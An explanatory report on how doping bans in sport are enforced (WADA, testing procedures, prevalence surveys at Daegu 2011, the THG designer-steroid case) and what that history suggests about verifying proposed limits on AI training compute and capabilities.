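# What enforcement of enhancement bans in sport teaches about verifying AI limits

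## How doping bans are enforced, and what limits on AI would have to verify

Anti-doping is the system of rules, tests and penalties meant to keep athletes in organised sport from taking performance-enhancing drugs. Testing at the Olympic Games began in 1968, and a single rulebook now covers most international sport. Researchers have proposed limits on the most advanced AI models, such as a cap on the computation used to train one. Verification is how one party to such a limit could check whether another is keeping it. In both fields, an inspector has to learn what a competitor is doing when the competitor has good reason to hide it. Sports officials have almost sixty years of experience of how that goes wrong, but there is almost no experience of verifying limits on AI because most of them are still proposals.

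### Who runs doping control

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) condemned doping in 1938 but had no way to test for it. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) traces the first anti-doping institutions to the death of Knud Enemark Jensen, a Danish cyclist who had taken amphetamines and crashed at the 1960 Games in Rome. The IOC set up a doping subcommittee in 1962. Its first tests, at the 1968 Winter Games in Grenoble, looked for alcohol, amphetamines, ephedrine and cannabis, and produced no official positives. Over the next thirty years, only 53 athletes tested positive at the Olympics, and the IOC treated the low number as a sign that its controls worked.

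That view became hard to defend in 1998, when French prosecutors raided the Festina cycling team at the Tour de France and exposed organised doping that sport's own controls had missed. Governments demanded an agency independent of the IOC, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded on 10 November 1999. Sport and governments each hold half the seats on its governing boards and pay half its budget. The latest budget is $56.3 million (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*).

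WADA's main jobs are to publish the prohibited list (the substances and methods banned in sport), accredit laboratories, and check whether other organisations comply with the World Anti-Doping Code. Signing the Code is voluntary, but an international federation that refuses loses its place at the Olympics.

International federations, event organisers and 209 national anti-doping agencies do most of the testing. Wassong notes that the national agencies of France, Russia and the United Kingdom are government authorities, Germany's is a foundation that gets 60% of its support from the federal government, and Sweden's and Italy's are part of sport's own organisations. All of these arrangements leave the agency close to a government or a sports body that wants its athletes to win.

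The International Testing Agency (ITA) was founded in Lausanne in 2018, after the exposure of state-run doping in Russia, to keep such states from controlling testing. The IOC paid to start it but now covers only 9% of its annual budget of $60 million; most of the rest comes from federations and event organisers. According to the ITA's *The ITA Foundation Board reviews 2026 activities and approves new strategic plan*, it worked for 89 federations in 2026 and ran testing at more than 1,000 events. Host countries remain a concern, and in June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that the host's national agency have no part in choosing whom to test at a major event or in handling the results. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) adds that the Olympics already work this way.

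### One sample, from selection to appeal

WADA's *Doping Control*, a leaflet for athletes, lists three ways to choose whom to test: at random, by a fixed criterion such as finishing position, or by targeting a particular person. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), an athlete may have to give a sample at any time and place, although testers who come between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. should normally have a serious and specific suspicion of doping. The Code also requires athletes in a registered testing pool to report their whereabouts in advance. Three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months count as a doping violation, which can be established by a test or by other evidence.

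These demands follow from the detection window, the time after a dose during which a test can still find the drug. An athlete who knows the date of the next test can stop taking a drug early enough to pass. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) therefore tests athletes outside competition without advance notice, as its *Everyone does their part* describes. The International Testing Agency (2025) collected more than 44,400 samples in 2024, 54.6% of them out of competition.

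A doping control officer or a chaperone notifies the athlete, who then provides urine, blood or both. The urine goes into two bottles, A and B, which are sealed while the athlete watches. According to *Figuring out the Doping Control Process* (2024), a guide from the international university sports federation, FISU, the athlete also declares any medication or supplements from the previous seven days and can write down complaints about the procedure. The laboratory receives the bottles with an anonymised form and, according to the equestrian federation, FEI, cannot know the athlete's name or nationality.

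Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved can report a positive test (officially an "adverse analytical finding"), which means that it found a banned substance or its traces in a sample. The laboratory analyses the A bottle first. If the result is positive, the athlete may ask the laboratory to analyse the B bottle, and if B does not confirm A, any suspension that rests on the finding ends. The Code allows stored samples to be analysed again, even if they first tested negative, and the ITA keeps samples for ten years so that laboratories can retest them with methods that did not exist at the time of the event.

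Laboratories worldwide analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% of them, or roughly 2,300, were positive, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Some of these positives have a legitimate explanation, because athletes with a medical need can get an exemption for a banned drug. The 0.80% is also a share of samples rather than athletes, and survey research has put the share of athletes who dope far higher.

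After a positive test, the organisation that ordered it normally handles the case. It reviews the finding, notifies the athlete and, for most of the more serious substances, must impose a provisional suspension at once. The athlete has a right to a hearing before an impartial panel. The organisation must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability used in civil cases and the proof beyond reasonable doubt used in criminal ones. In individual sports, an athlete who commits a violation in connection with a test at a competition automatically loses the result, along with any medal and prize money.

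The standard ban is four years for an intentional violation and two years otherwise. For most substances the athlete must show that the violation was unintentional, but for "specified" substances, for which an innocent explanation is more plausible, the organisation must show that it was intentional. Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne that can hear the whole case afresh. If the athlete, the organisation and WADA all agree, they can skip the lower panel and go directly to CAS.

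A case can also proceed without a positive test. The Code allows proof by "any reliable means", including confessions, witness statements, documents and the biological passport. The passport records an athlete's blood or steroid values over time, and experts use it to infer doping from its effects. It is also a violation to tamper with a sample, refuse to give one, help another person dope, or retaliate against a whistleblower (an insider who reports a violation to an authority or the press).

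### Strict liability and deterrence

Doping rules rest on strict liability. An athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has committed a violation, whether or not they meant to take it or knew about it. Without this rule, an anti-doping body would also have to prove intent or knowledge, and nearly every accused athlete could blame a supplement.

A panel considers fault later, when it sets the penalty. An athlete who proves that a competitor sabotaged them despite every precaution can escape the ban entirely. An athlete whose doctor gave them a banned drug without saying so, or whose spouse or coach spiked their drink, can hope only for a shorter ban, because WADA holds athletes responsible for the people they trust with their food and medicine. The Code allows this harshness to innocent athletes so that a laboratory result can settle a case. According to Sport Integrity Australia,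 a new Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 2*, New Zealand's text of the new rules, keeps strict liability.

Since no agency can test everyone all the time, the system depends on athletes' expecting to be caught. Overbye (2017), in *Deterrence by risk of detection?*, calls deterrence through detection a central paradigm of anti-doping policy. The theory comes from criminology and assumes that people weigh the rewards of an offence against its risks. Speakers at a science symposium held by USADA named three perceptions that enter into the decision: the certainty of punishment, its severity, and its "celerity", or speed. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

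expected cost of doping = *p* × *S* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance of punishment as the athlete sees it, *S* is the loss that punishment would bring, and *d* is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks the longer punishment takes. If an athlete sees a one in fifty chance of a four-year ban and expects it to come promptly, so that *d* is 1, the expected loss is about 29 days of sport. Doubling the ban to eight years raises it to 58 days. Keeping the ban at four years but raising the chance of being caught to one in five raises it to 292 days. Sporting careers are short, which leaves little room to increase severity, while certainty can often rise many times over. Delay matters for a similar reason, because an athlete loses little from a ban that arrives after retirement and may have spent the prize money long before.

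The formula is a simplification, and the evidence behind the theory is mixed. Moston, Engelberg and Skinner (2018), in *Athletes’ and coaches’ perceptions of deterrents to performance-enhancing drug use*, point out that deterrents generally fail against serious crime but can work for certain kinds of offence and offender. Deterrence also depends more on what athletes believe about the tests than on how good the tests are. A test that athletes haven't heard of won't deter them, however good it is, and a weak test may deter them for a while if they fear it.

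### Training compute, compute caps and capability limits

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations that adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each essentially one addition or multiplication. One threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and sustains 40% of that rate in practice, would take almost 800 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

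Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. The first uses the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. The second uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. An inspector who can obtain both estimates can check one against the other.

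Compute appeals to regulators because more capable models tend to use more of it, and because developers can estimate it before training begins. It also leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that large training runs need big data centres and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board judges that current methods for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate for verification.

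Compute caps and capability limits require different checks. A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. To enforce it, an inspector has to find the large clusters of chips and establish what ran on them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore considers two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. A capability limit forbids building or releasing a model whose abilities exceed a stated level, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws. To enforce it, an inspector needs a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, and some assurance that the tested model is the one in use.

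A compute cap is easier to define, but it restricts only a proxy for the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an ideal agreement might approve each dangerous project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The science is too immature for that, so the paper uses compute instead. Compute is also becoming a worse proxy. Erben and colleagues observe that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and that newer models gain some of their ability from extra computation when they answer questions after training.

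Doping rules are closer to a compute cap than to a capability limit, because they restrict how athletes get faster but not how fast they may run. Sport therefore has little direct experience with anything like a capability limit.

Existing law goes less far than either. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but they do not limit how large a model the developer can train. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models before release. Developers supply much of the information in such arrangements, and the UN Scientific Advisory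 Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. A cap agreed between states exists only in drafts, and licences for large training runs and chips that can prove what they have computed are also still proposals.

### Which failures would recur

Writers on AI verification usually look to arms control for precedents. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, starts from nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and from export controls, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds financial regulation. An article in War on the Rocks uses the method of arms control more than its strategy, focusing on what an inspector must observe, what else the observation would reveal, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. No author appears to have compared AI verification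 with anti-doping, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

Doping control has failed in four ways that bear on AI. The first is detection lag, the time between the first use of a way to break a rule and the first reliable means of detecting it. During that time, users of a new drug pass their tests. The second is evasion by states, in which a government that should police its athletes runs the doping itself. The third is dependence on whistleblowers, in which a violation stays hidden until an insider talks, however many samples laboratories analyse. The fourth is late detection, in which proof arrives years after the medals are awarded.

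Whether each failure would recur under a compute cap or a capability limit depends on what caused it in sport. Some of those causes may be absent for AI. An athlete's body clears a drug, which removes the evidence, whereas a large data centre is hard to move or conceal. Other conditions look worse for AI. Sports bodies can exclude a federation that rejects their rules, but no organisation has comparable power over the states where the leading developers work.

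## Daegu 2011: how much doping the tests missed

The small share of samples that test positive does not show how many athletes dope. In 2011 WADA asked a group of researchers to measure doping with a survey whose answers could not be traced to individual athletes. They surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues estimated in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* that 43.6% of athletes at Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had knowingly doped in the previous twelve months. Drug tests at the same events produced 2 positives among 440 athletes at Daegu (0.5%) and 24 among 670 in Doha (3.6%).

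Other researchers, including one of the study's own authors, have since argued that the survey figures are too high to take at face value.

### How randomized response works

An athlete who admits to doping risks a ban, so a direct question invites a false denial. Randomized response, which dates from 1965, protects the athlete by mixing the honest answers with random noise. Athletes at the two events took the survey on a tablet computer, in four steps:

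1. The athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew, such as a parent, and told nobody who it was.
2. If that person's birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question: was the person born between January and June?
3. If the birthday fell on the 11th or later, the athlete answered a different question: had they knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past twelve months?
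4. The athlete pressed "yes" or "no". The tablet recorded the answer but not which question it belonged to.

A "yes" might therefore mean that the athlete had doped, or only that the athlete's mother was born on 3 March. Researchers can't tell which, but they know roughly how birthdays are spread over the year, so they can subtract the expected number of harmless answers:

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)*q*) / *p*

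Here π is the share of athletes who doped, λ is the share of all answers that were "yes", *p* is the chance of getting the doping question, and *q* is the chance of a "yes" to the birthday question. About two-thirds of birthdays fall after the 10th of the month, so *p* is 2/3, and about half fall between January and June, so *q* is 1/2. According to the study's *Appendix* (2017), 45.8% of the 1,202 usable answers at Daegu were "yes". This gives

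π = (0.458 − 1/3 × 1/2) / (2/3) ≈ 0.437,

or 43.6% without the rounding. In whole numbers, about 550 athletes answered "yes". Some 400 athletes should have received the birthday question, and about 200 of them should have said "yes" to it. The other 350 came from the 800 or so who received the doping question. In Doha λ was 54.7%, which gives 57.1%.

The noise makes the margin of error about one and a half times what a direct question would give, and the 95% confidence interval at Daegu runs from 39.4% to 47.9%. At each event, 93% of the athletes approached took part. In Doha the researchers also used the technique to ask about vitamins and other supplements, and their estimate that 70.1% of athletes used them was close to what other studies of elite athletes had found.

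### Errors that could raise or lower the estimate

The estimate would be too low if some dopers lied when asked about doping. If one in ten at Daegu did, the true figure would be 48.6%. The estimate could also be too high, mainly because athletes had to press "yes" twice to reach the questions, and some may have kept pressing it without reading. According to the *Appendix*, the true figure would be 34.7% if 10% of athletes at Daegu answered this way, and 8.9% if 30% did.

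To check for this, Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest answers. The Daegu estimate fell to 31.4% when they removed the fastest 30%, and it hardly changed when they removed more. The Doha estimate settled between 45% and 49%. They treat 30% as the minimum for Daegu and 45% as the minimum for Doha, which are easier to defend than the headline numbers.

### A second survey and a lower answer

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gave much lower estimates for the same events, 21.2% at Daegu and 10.6% in Doha. It used answers to a different survey, the single sample count, although other authors have described it as a reanalysis of the original data. Athletes at Daegu completed both surveys, while in Doha a separate group of 954 completed the single sample count. Petróczi was an author of the original study and had led the development of the single sample count.

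In this format, an athlete reads five statements and reports only how many are true. Four are about birthdays, each with an even chance of being true, and one is an admission of doping. Because an answer of five would reveal doping, "0 or 5" is a single option. If nobody doped, the average count would be two, and doping should push it higher. With "0 or 5" counted as zero, the average was about 1.8 at Daegu and 1.95 in Doha. Those averages would imply a negative number of dopers, so many athletes must have reported too few true statements. The two research teams disagree about why.

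Petróczi and colleagues assume that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the low answers at random. Their model fits the Daegu answers best if 31.9% of athletes did this. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) reply that athletes may also have lost count, because they had to keep the total in their heads. Their model of the same answers gives minimum doping estimates of 36.7% for Daegu and 39.9% for Doha. Petróczi's model fits the Daegu answers better and Ulrich's fits the Doha answers better, so the data do not show which is right.

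| Basis of the figure | Daegu | Pan Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Single sample count, Petróczi's model | 21.2% (9.7–32.7) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4) |
| Single sample count, Ulrich's model | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |
| Randomized response, fastest 30% removed | 31.4% (26.5–36.3) | 49.1% (43.5–54.8) |
| Randomized response, all answers | 43.6% (39.4–47.9) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8) |

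*Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.*

The best evidence against the low estimates comes from the answers about supplements. Petróczi's model implies that only 8.6% of athletes in Doha had used supplements in a year, but the usual finding is about 70%. Petróczi and colleagues also report that about 37% of 653 doping control forms listed supplements taken in the few days before a test. Because the model is so inaccurate on supplements, it is a poor guide to doping among the same athletes.

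Petróczi's team has a good argument against the high estimates too. Many countries do not record all births, and officials often enter 1 January when they don't know the date. An athlete who thought of a person with that birthday would always be sent to the harmless birthday question and answer "yes". If one athlete in ten did this, the formula would turn a true doping rate of 30% into an estimate of 39.5%, and removing the fastest answers would not correct it, but nobody knows how many did. The team also suggests that some athletes avoided the doping question by answering the birthday question instead, which would pull the estimate towards 50%. This explains less of the high estimate. By the *Appendix*'s calculation, the true figure would still be 41% if 30% of those who received the doping question at Daegu had switched.

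Blood samples provide a check that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. Researchers used the blood values of 569 endurance athletes at Daegu to estimate that 18% had manipulated their blood, with an interval of 14% to 22%. Petróczi and colleagues take this as support for their lower figure. But the estimate covers only blood doping, and only in the events where it helps most, so it can't rule out a higher total for all doping.

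Despite the dispute, the evidence for Daegu supports a doping rate of roughly 20% to 45%, and the lower half of that range looks somewhat more reliable. The Doha estimates are too far apart to support any useful range. Even 21.2% is more than forty times the share of positive tests at Daegu, whereas the lowest Doha estimate is only three times the share of positive tests there.

### Estimates for other athletes

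Surveys elsewhere have produced lower numbers. For *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) questioned American athletes directly in spring 2020. Of the 1,398 in the final sample, between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something on the prohibited list in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. Athletes most often reported using cannabis in competition (4.2%). Only 2.9% reported using drugs or methods, such as anabolic steroids, that athletes use mainly to dope.

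This does not refute the Daegu estimates. More than half of the American athletes were in sports that USADA considers low-risk, such as badminton and golf, while everyone at Daegu competed in athletics. Direct questions also miss a lot of doping. In a German study that Petróczi and colleagues cite, 0.2% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly, compared with 6.8% under randomized response.

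*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used randomized response or similar techniques, including both Daegu surveys. It estimates that 14.1% of competitive athletes in samples from several sports had doped in the past year, with an interval of 8.9% to 21.1%. The samples range from schoolboys to international competitors, so if doping is more common at the top, the average should be lower than the rate at a world championship. The answers are also noisy because, in the studies that measured it, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the instructions. Most studies did not correct for this.

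All these figures describe what athletes admitted at a particular time. The Daegu answers are now fifteen years old, and Ulrich and colleagues say their analysis does not show how common doping is today.

### Why a low share of positives is ambiguous

About 1% of tests are positive each year, and Sagoe and colleagues put sanctioned violations at 0.6% to 0.7% of tested athletes. Two very different situations could produce such numbers. If false positives are rare, then

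share of positive tests = share of athletes who dope × chance that a test catches a doper.

A positive rate of 1% could mean that 2% of athletes dope and tests catch half of them, or that 40% dope and tests catch one in forty. Davoren and colleagues point out that a programme would catch nobody if it deterred everyone or if its tests never worked. The IOC overlooked the second possibility when it took its few early positives as a sign of success.

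A survey can estimate how many athletes doped, including those the tests missed. If the tested athletes at Daegu doped at the same rate as the surveyed ones, the tests there caught between 1% and 2% of those who had doped in the past year. Many of the others had probably stopped early enough for the drug to clear, so the laboratory may have made no mistakes. Retests of stored samples can catch some of these athletes, but only if a trace of the drug remains.

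Dividing Sagoe's sanction rate by the 14.1% estimate suggests that roughly one doper in twenty receives a sanction in a given year. The chance for a deliberate doper may be lower, because some sanctions go to athletes who broke the rules by accident. With a four-year ban and no delay, the expected loss is 73 days of sport for a year of doping, which some athletes would accept for a medal.

The Athletics Integrity Unit, the independent body that polices doping in track and field, had 62 international cases in 2021 and 100 in 2024, according to SportsNow's *AIU Chief Warns Global Anti‑Doping Fight Has ‘Stalled’*. The increase may mean that doping became more common, or that the unit got better at finding it.

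The unit's chair, David Howman, does not regard the rising caseload as success. Howman, previously WADA's director general for 13 years, told the World Conference on Doping in Sport in Busan, South Korea, in December 2025 that the system "has stalled" and that "intentional dopers at elite level are evading detection" (Howman, 2025, *AIU Intervention 2025 World Conference on Doping in Sport*). He included his own unit among those not catching enough of them. He partly blamed compliance rules that require a minimum of testing from every organisation, because an agency can meet them with tests that have no chance of catching a sophisticated doper. He asked for more research, better investigations and more open data.

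Howman gave no estimate of how many dopers escape, and there seems to have been no direct public rebuttal. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, a study of sports medicine professionals, comes closest to one, concluding from the available data that most athletes under WADA's rules do not dope. Davoren and colleagues conclude the same about elite athletes in the United States. Howman could still be right, since most athletes may be clean while most dopers go uncaught.

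Sports bodies have been slow to publish the evidence that would test these views. The Daegu survey was not published until 2017, nearly six years after it was conducted, while WADA, the athletics federation and the researchers negotiated over who could release the results. When the study appeared, the Athletics Integrity Unit said it was "in no doubt" that doping in athletics was well above the reported positives, according to Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships* (2017). The unit could not have learned this from the positives alone. Counting only detected violations does not show how well a regime works, and the organisations that run it have little reason to fund a separate estimate that may embarrass them.

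## The designer steroid THG: a drug no test looked for

Some dopers pass their tests by stopping a drug early enough for it to clear, while others pass with the drug still in their urine because the laboratory is not looking for it. Until 2003, athletes could pass with tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) in their urine, a steroid that a chemist had made to evade the tests. Testers identified it only after a coach sent them a used syringe.

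### From a phone call to five positive tests

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told USADA that Victor Conte was supplying athletes with an undetectable steroid. Conte had founded the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a supplement company in Burlingame, California. A syringe arrived by overnight delivery the next day, according to USADA's timeline of the case. It held only a residue, so a staff member rinsed it with methanol and sent the liquid to Don Catlin, who ran the Olympic-accredited laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

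In the week of 16 June, Catlin's team found that the residue contained an anabolic steroid, a muscle-building relative of testosterone, that they had never seen. They had worked out its structure by mid-July. USADA asked an Australian laboratory to make a reference supply and a chemist at the University of Minnesota to check the structure independently. In late August, USADA sent some THG to a primate centre in Texas, where researchers gave it to a baboon to see what would appear in the urine. On 23 September, 110 days after the phone call, UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive for THG.

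Catlin hid the work even from most of his own staff, because athletes who heard of it would have stopped taking the drug before a test was ready. The secrecy mattered at the US championships, held from 19 to 21 June, while the laboratory was still studying the residue. THG users competed there and passed the standard tests. USADA later had about 350 samples from the championships retested, along with 100 taken from track athletes out of competition and 100 from other Olympic sports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Intentional Doping of the Worst Sort’ Found Among U.S. Track Athletes*. Four athletes at the championships turned out to have taken THG.

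Eight people took two months to identify the drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Breaking the Code* reports that a $100,000 grant from USADA made this possible. Catlin had meant to spend the money on predicting which steroids underground chemists would make next, but identifying the drug in the syringe used up most of it.

### Why the standard screen missed THG

In 2003, laboratories screened for steroids in two main stages. A gas chromatograph vaporised the sample and separated its compounds, which came out one after another. A mass spectrometer then broke each compound into fragments and measured their masses. Each compound produces a characteristic pattern of fragments, which the laboratory compared with the patterns of banned drugs. This is called a targeted test because the analyst decides in advance which compounds to look for.

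No laboratory had a chemical fingerprint for THG, because nobody had made it before Patrick Arnold, a chemist and bodybuilder, invented it. Cotton explains in *THG* that the obvious way to make it is to add hydrogen to gestrinone, a drug used to treat endometriosis, in a single reaction. THG also broke down during the analysis. Laboratories treat urine with a chemical that makes each steroid show up as one sharp peak, but THG produced about 25 small peaks that did not look like a steroid. Catlin said he didn't know whether its maker had intended this.

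Norbolethone, an earlier BALCO steroid, was easier to catch. A drug company had tested it in the 1960s but never sold it, so its chemical fingerprint was on record, as *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* points out. In 2002 an analyst in Catlin's laboratory recognised an unusual peak in a cyclist's sample as norbolethone. The laboratory also kept a binder of several dozen unidentified peaks, any of which might have been a new steroid, a herb or a rare medicine.

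The syringe also contained a trace of norbolethone, which suggested that the unknown drug had a similar skeleton. Some of the drug's fragments matched those of gestrinone and trenbolone, another steroid, and a precise measurement of its mass indicated the formula C21H28O2. The chemists sketched possible structures, synthesised the most likely one, and found that it gave the same fingerprint as the residue. They still needed an additive to keep THG intact before they could test urine for it.

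### The athletes and the coach

The new test accounted for only about half of the main BALCO bans. Federal agents searched BALCO on 3 September 2003, and USADA later brought cases against athletes who had never tested positive for THG.

| Athlete | Basis of the case | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Dwain Chambers | THG test | 2 years |
| John McEwen | THG and modafinil tests | 2 years |
| Melissa Price | THG test | 2 years |
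| Kevin Toth | THG and modafinil tests | 2 years |
| Regina Jacobs | THG test | 4 years |
| Kelli White | Other evidence | 2 years |
| Alvin Harrison | Other evidence | 4 years |
| Michelle Collins | Other evidence | 8 years, later 4 |
| Chryste Gaines | Other evidence | 2 years |
| Tim Montgomery | Other evidence | 2 years |

*Modafinil is a stimulant. Several other athletes received sanctions for modafinil alone.*

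The best-known customer was the sprinter Marion Jones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she admitted in October 2007 that she had taken performance-enhancing drugs for about a year, beginning before the 2000 Olympics. She lost the three gold and two bronze medals she had won at those Games.

The anonymous caller was Trevor Graham, who had coached Jones and Montgomery until they left him in 2002. He identified himself in Athens in August 2004, after another of his sprinters, Justin Gatlin, had won the Olympic 100 metres. "I was just a coach doing the right thing," he said, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Getting Desperate for an Injection of Good News*. Press reports suggested other motives. Sports Illustrated's *Speed For Sale* (2004) repeated a newspaper's account that Graham was feuding with Conte over money Conte said Montgomery owed him. FloTrack's *Is Trevor Graham Still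 Coaching Despite a Lifetime Ban* (2016) attributed the tip to rivalry between sprint coaches.

Graham also had ties to doping. Five of his athletes had tested positive between 1999 and 2004. In 2008 a court convicted him of lying to federal investigators in the BALCO case, and USADA (2008) banned him for life after charging him with possessing, trafficking and administering banned drugs. He served a year of home confinement and still maintained that he had done nothing wrong, according to China Daily's *Disgraced Graham says he did nothing wrong* (2009). USADA therefore discovered THG because of a quarrel, a rivalry or, at best, the conscience of a coach it later banned, and it could not have planned for any of these.

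### Banning drugs before anyone names them

Conte argued that no sports body had banned THG and that no study had shown it to build muscle. The first point failed because athletics already prohibited substances related to those on its list. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *USADA v/Ch. Gaines* notes that by the time Gaines's case reached the court, nobody disputed that the rules covered THG.

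Athletes had used the second point successfully before. Several who tested positive for bromantan, an obscure stimulant, at the 1996 Olympics argued at CAS that there was too little evidence that it improved performance. Craig Kammerer, a member of the testing team, found some old research, but it was all in Russian and the court rejected it. There may be no research at all on a new designer drug, and scientists can't ethically give an unapproved drug to volunteers just to prove that it improves performance.

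The prohibited list now avoids both problems. Most of its classes name some examples and also cover any substance with a similar structure or effect. In the 2011 list, WADA added a category, S0, for drugs that fit no other class. It covers substances that no government health authority has approved for human treatment, including experimental drugs and ones that companies have abandoned. WADA's *Explanatory Notes on the 2011 Prohibited List* (2010) gives the abuse of such drugs as the reason.

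Under WADA's *2012 Prohibited List Summary of Major Modifications and Explanatory Notes* (2011), a designer drug that resembles a listed steroid counts as a steroid, and S0 applies only if no other category fits. The category affects the penalty, because drugs in S0 are "specified" substances, which makes a four-year ban harder to impose. The 2027 list, which takes effect on 1 January, adds peptides to the examples in S0, and the Sport Integrity Commission warns athletes that a peptide can be prohibited even if the list does not name it.

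These rules settle whether a drug is legal once someone has found it, but they don't help a laboratory find it. Even listing a drug by name may not lead to its detection. Trestolone is on the list by name, scientists have known since the 1960s that it builds muscle, and online sellers offer it. Yet laboratories have reported no positive tests for it in two decades, according to Piper, Fusshöller and Thevis (2025), in *Investigations Into the Human Metabolism of Trestolone (7α‐Methyl‐19‐Nortestosterone)*. Athletes may not be using it. Piper and colleagues suggest instead that trestolone and its breakdown products are hard to detect with the standard analysis, and they have gone back to study what the body turns it into.

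When WADA introduced S0, Verroken (2011) observed that enforcing it might require investigators as well as chemists, because records of orders and payments for an unapproved drug can also prove doping.

### Attempts to find unknown drugs

Catlin wanted to get ahead of the underground chemists by having his laboratory make the likely new steroids itself and prepare a test for each. He reasoned that anyone designing a steroid would start from one of about two dozen that already worked. But *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays* calls the number of possible variants "almost limitless". Charles Yesalis, a doping researcher at Penn State, favoured more money for laboratories too, but suggested that undercover operations might achieve more than testing. The breakthrough on THG came from outside the laboratory, which gives his suggestion limited support.

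WADA has used its contacts with drug companies to learn about experimental drugs they are developing before those drugs reach the market. These include selective androgen receptor modulators (SARMs), which act on the same receptor in the body as steroids. Researchers can also prepare before a drug appears in sport. *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition* (Thevis, Kuuranne and Geyer, 2026) describes work on LY305, a SARM still in development. Chemists exposed it to preparations of human liver, found 18 breakdown products, and recommended some of them as targets for routine tests.

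Laboratories can detect tiny amounts of a drug they already know. In one experiment that Thevis and colleagues review, volunteers swallowed a millionth of a gram of the SARM S-23, and it was still detectable in their urine after an average of more than ten days. Laboratories reported 139 SARM findings in 2023. These results are good evidence that early preparation produces working tests, though some of those athletes may have taken a contaminated supplement, and the figure does not measure how many users went undetected. Cooperation with companies would not have exposed THG, because no company was developing it.

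A broader method looks for features that a whole family of drugs shares. *Screening for unknown synthetic steroids in human urine* describes a search for fragments common to steroids with similar structures, which can detect a steroid that isn't on file. After THG, the next designer steroid was desoxymethyltestosterone (DMT). Customs officers seized a shipment of it at the US–Canadian border, and an anonymous e-mail alerted WADA. Existing tests would probably have caught it anyway, according to Nicholls in *Drug testers could be one step ahead*, because its maker had left in place a chemical group that laboratories already knew how to spot. WADA's scientists searched stored samples from several sports and found no DMT. But a chemist who knows which features the laboratories look for can try to design a steroid without them.

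Bioassays avoid that problem by testing what a drug does. They can use cells that carry the androgen receptor, which steroids act on. These cells respond when a substance activates the receptor, whatever the substance's structure. THG triggered this response in yeast cells, and researchers later detected it in a urine sample by combining a bioassay with mass spectrometry. But the body's own testosterone also activates the receptor, so a response is only a reason to investigate further, and a chemist still has to identify the drug. Thevis and colleagues see bioassays as a possible way to decide which athletes to target or which samples to retest.

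Fully untargeted screening, which records everything in a sample and searches for anomalies, is at an earlier stage. *Rapid Annotation Strategy for in Vivo Phase II Metabolites of Anabolic–Androgenic Steroids* (Koomen, Leaptrot and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to pick out unknown breakdown products of two steroids in urine. The researchers knew which drug each volunteer had taken, whereas a doping laboratory that finds an unfamiliar peak doesn't know which drug produced it. Another group, hoping to recognise doping by its effects, measured 597 fats and related molecules in the blood of 14 women who took testosterone for 28 days. Few of them changed significantly, and the changes were too small to be of immediate use. Thevis and colleagues describe the methods in common use as "exclusively targeted" and say it is still an open question whether this is the best approach.

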